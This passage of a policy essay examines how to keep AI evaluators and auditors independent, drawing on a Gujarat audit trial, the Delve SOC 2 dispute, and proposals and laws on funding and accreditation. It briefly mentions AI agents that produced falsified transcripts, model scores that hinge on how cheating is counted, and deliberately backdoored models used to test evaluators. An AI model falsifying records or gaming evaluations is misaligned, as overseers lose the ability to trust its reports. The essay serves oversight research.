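The formula assumes that the auditor has looked for faults. Many of the Gujarat auditors probably saved money by not taking samples, which left them with no findings to hide. The formula also leaves out conscience and any benefit an auditor gets from reporting faults. A nonprofit evaluator may win respect and donations for a tough finding, which makes hiding it less attractive but could also tempt the evaluator to exaggerate. A back-check can catch both understated and exaggerated findings.

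For AI evaluators, *A* is mostly access. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so paying it from a central fund would change little as long as companies could still stop giving it access. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators should keep their funding after an unflattering report would protect their income but not their access. Bringing *A* close to zero would require someone other than the company to decide which evaluators get access.

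*p* is also low, because few people could catch an evaluator who left something out. A second evaluator with the same access could, as could an employee who leaked the evidence. Otherwise, the public might learn of the omission only after an accident.

### Delve and the identical audit reports

In 2026, a dispute over computer-security audits raised the question of how much an auditor's signature can be trusted when someone else prepares the work. Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security measures. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, said its software could get companies through these audits in days rather than months.

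In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of supplying fabricated evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the post, Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place. The post also alleges that Delve recorded security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither, and that outside audit firms signed the resulting reports with little or no checking.

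Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet of links to clients' audit reports, which Delve had accidentally left open to the public. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports that deepdelver counted, 493 contained the same sentence in the section that should describe the client's own security. The 494 included 259 "Type II" reports, for which an auditor has to test whether the security measures worked over a period of months. The test conclusions in all 259 were identical, including the same missing word. All 259 also stated that the client had no security incidents, no departing customers and no significant changes in key staff. Some reports contained the auditor's favourable verdict before the client had filled in the description of its business.

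These cannot have been 259 separate findings. If 95% of companies lost no customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. A shared template explains the match far better, but templates have innocent uses. Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could replace the standard text after doing the tests. The leak therefore supports the claim that somebody wrote the conclusions in advance, but it is weaker evidence about what the auditors did before they signed.

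Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that customers can choose their own auditor, that the templates come from auditors, and that reports naturally overlap because clients adopt standard sets of security measures. It later said that it does not fake evidence or sign reports, and that independent licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. It has also called the anonymous posts a mix of fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

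By early April 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator had cut ties with Delve, which it had backed. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* quotes Delve's chief operating officer confirming the split. Hills reported for the news site Villpress that Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Villpress still described the allegations as contested, and the investor's loss of trust does not establish whether the audits were sound.

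If the allegations are true, the formula helps to explain them. The post claims that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went to one of two audit firms. If either firm rejected one client's evidence, it would risk losing hundreds of others, since Delve could send them elsewhere. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns accountants about the same conflict, saying that people could question their independence if the platform that refers clients to them has promised those clients a favourable result.

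The chance of exposure was also small. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and each one looks normal when read alone, so only someone who had hundreds of them could see the repetition. According to the post, a few buyers did the equivalent of a back-check by asking the writer's company for the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had never had one, and it lost several sales while buyers' security reviews dragged on. Other buyers reportedly never opened the report.

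Those buyers may have taken on a legal risk without realising it. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones facing legal trouble.

### Assurance levels measure what the auditor could see

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The scale would help readers see whether an evaluator had checked the company's statements or mostly accepted them.

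A higher assurance level protects more against a company that deceives its auditor than against an auditor who misleads the public. The Gujarat auditors could put a probe in the chimney, but their reports could still be false even if the company hadn't deceived them. An evaluator who has complete access and strongly wants to be invited back could leave something important out of a report with a high assurance level.

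The paper addresses this elsewhere. It calls for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also proposes that someone examine the quality of audits and publish the results, and that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" have the power to take away accreditation. This body, modelled on the PCAOB, would raise both *p* and *R* if it repeated some of the audit work instead of only reviewing the paperwork.

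The paper is more tentative about pay. It calls for exploring alternatives to payment by the audited company, but leaves the question unresolved. The Gujarat results suggest that this question deserves higher priority. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would sell related services, so they have a stake in how the market develops, though it isn't clear that this made them cautious about payment.

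### A fund that assigns the evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat scheme. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The law would make AI companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay an IVO for each job, and neither the companies nor the IVOs would have any say in running the fund.

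Another body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. It would inspect some evaluations chosen at random, some that were especially important and some that had drawn credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated failings would get no new work while the body reviewed its status. Part of the fund would pay for other evaluators to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block this. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

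The paper points out that letting companies choose and pay their own assessors has failed before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper also describes working alternatives. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust to support the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. The trust separates the board's funding from Meta's managers, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

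This design is promising on the evidence from Gujarat because it changes who chooses, who pays and who checks, all at once. Copying it for AI would still be difficult. The two regions of Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it had work for. The paper describes the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small, and that pool overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. If only three organisations can test a model for some dangerous ability, a company can guess who is coming and might hope to hire some of their staff later. That possible job would remain part of *A* even after the fund removed the fee.

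Back-checks are also harder in AI evaluation. A college in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same kind of equipment and expect a similar reading. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and instructions, and might still honestly disagree with the first. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed enormously depending on how it counted cheating, and it would be hard to accuse an evaluator of lying for publishing only the most convenient estimate.

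Checks would work better on facts than on judgements. A second team can find out whether an evaluator ran a test 500 times, read the files it listed or left out a bad score. It would find it much harder to prove that "low risk" was a dishonest conclusion. This is a reason to make evaluators state facts separately from judgements, and to back-check the facts first.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

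Audits of AI agents raise a further problem because the auditor may itself rely on AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes giving each audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest becomes the overall grade. If a regulator's auditor used the company's own AI model to read the company's reports, the audit would get 0, regardless of the regulator's standing.

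Their concern about shared technology has some measurements behind it. If *n* auditors tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. In a study they cite, nine AI judges from seven families of models carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3. In the Hugging Face investigation, a model from another company would therefore have been a better check than a second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, but by less than one might hope.

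Ghanem and Al-Bander also distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers. In one of their examples, a system signed records of thousands of web pages but had stopped reading dozens of them at its size limit, so those signatures were valid but covered only the beginning of each page. They want every important record to state whether the observation finished and what it left out. And they want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their false-alarm rate next to their detection rate, since an auditor could catch every fault by flagging everything.

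The Gujarat trial can test the scale for who controls the auditor. An outside firm paid by the company it audits gets a 2. To get a 3, the auditor must be appointed and paid by a third party and have an enforceable right of access. The paper's numerical example explicitly assumes that a grade 2 auditor reports 90% of the faults it finds. Gujarat's auditors under the old rules would have earned a 2, and they reported about 35% of violations. The two figures are not quite comparable, because some of those auditors had probably not looked. Even so, the step from 2 to 3 may be much larger than the model allows. The paper's provisional minimum of 2 for high-risk systems, with a 3 required only for safety-critical ones, looks too lenient on this evidence.

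Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can also discard useful information. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack would get at most a 2 for control, because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI's own logs would get a 1, and using GPT-5.6 Sol to read about agents that partly ran on the same model might get a 0. The overall grade could then be 0, the same as for an AI agent reporting on itself, even though the investigation uncovered falsified transcripts. Readers would learn more from the separate grades, which auditors are also required to publish.

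### What the law requires

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to test the model themselves and have qualified, independent outsiders test it too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The company chooses the evaluator, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules.

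California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. Several newer measures go further. *Key Institutional Considerations* surveyed them as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an outside evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | No body named |
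| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No | State Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | No | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five bodies |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, the largest developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
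| Great American AI Act (federal) | Draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, twice a year | CAISI |

Of these laws in force, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo audits. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If developers still choose and pay them, that rule could keep out an auditor who owns shares in the company, but auditors would still hope to be hired again the next year. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, so its audits need not cover ordinary harms.

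Some provisions could make the incentives worse. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient verifier. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from being sued except for wilful misconduct. A careful evaluator might need that protection to work at all, since companies could otherwise threaten to sue over unfavourable findings. But the protection would also lower *R* for a careless evaluator, so it makes more sense alongside frequent back-checks.

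The companies' 2026 pledge to work with outside evaluators, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. *Key Institutional Considerations* treats it as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies continue to choose and pay their own evaluators, and warns that this could weaken independent verification. A company that keeps the pledge is more likely to have its systems examined by outsiders, but the pledge doesn't stop it from choosing a different evaluator after an unwelcome report.

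### Who accredits AI evaluators

The criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators do not yet exist, according to the same paper. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have only their reputations to rely on. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that certify an organisation's system for managing AI, but such a certificate concerns the organisation's procedures. It would not show whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

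California will probably have one of the first official schemes. Organisations that want its IVO title will have to satisfy the state by 2028 that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. These requirements are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors already had degrees, regular recertification and a standard reporting format. Until the experiment, however, their clients could dismiss them, and they faced no risk of a second team turning up the following week to check their work.

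An accreditor could also test evaluators with cases whose answers it already knows. Forensic laboratories do something similar, and the paper suggests mixing the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators cannot recognize them. Duflo and colleagues cite a related theoretical argument, by the economist Rahman, for secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. In AI, an accreditor could train a model to behave badly in one situation and give it to an evaluator as a normal assignment. This would avoid some of the difficulty with back-checks, because the accreditor would know that the fault was there.

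A test using a model with planted faults would show only whether evaluators find and report faults that somebody knows how to plant. The accreditor could prepare the model from publicly available weights without a developer's help. But evaluators who recognised the test would probably take more care than usual, so the accreditor would need a developer to help hide it among real assignments and keep it secret.
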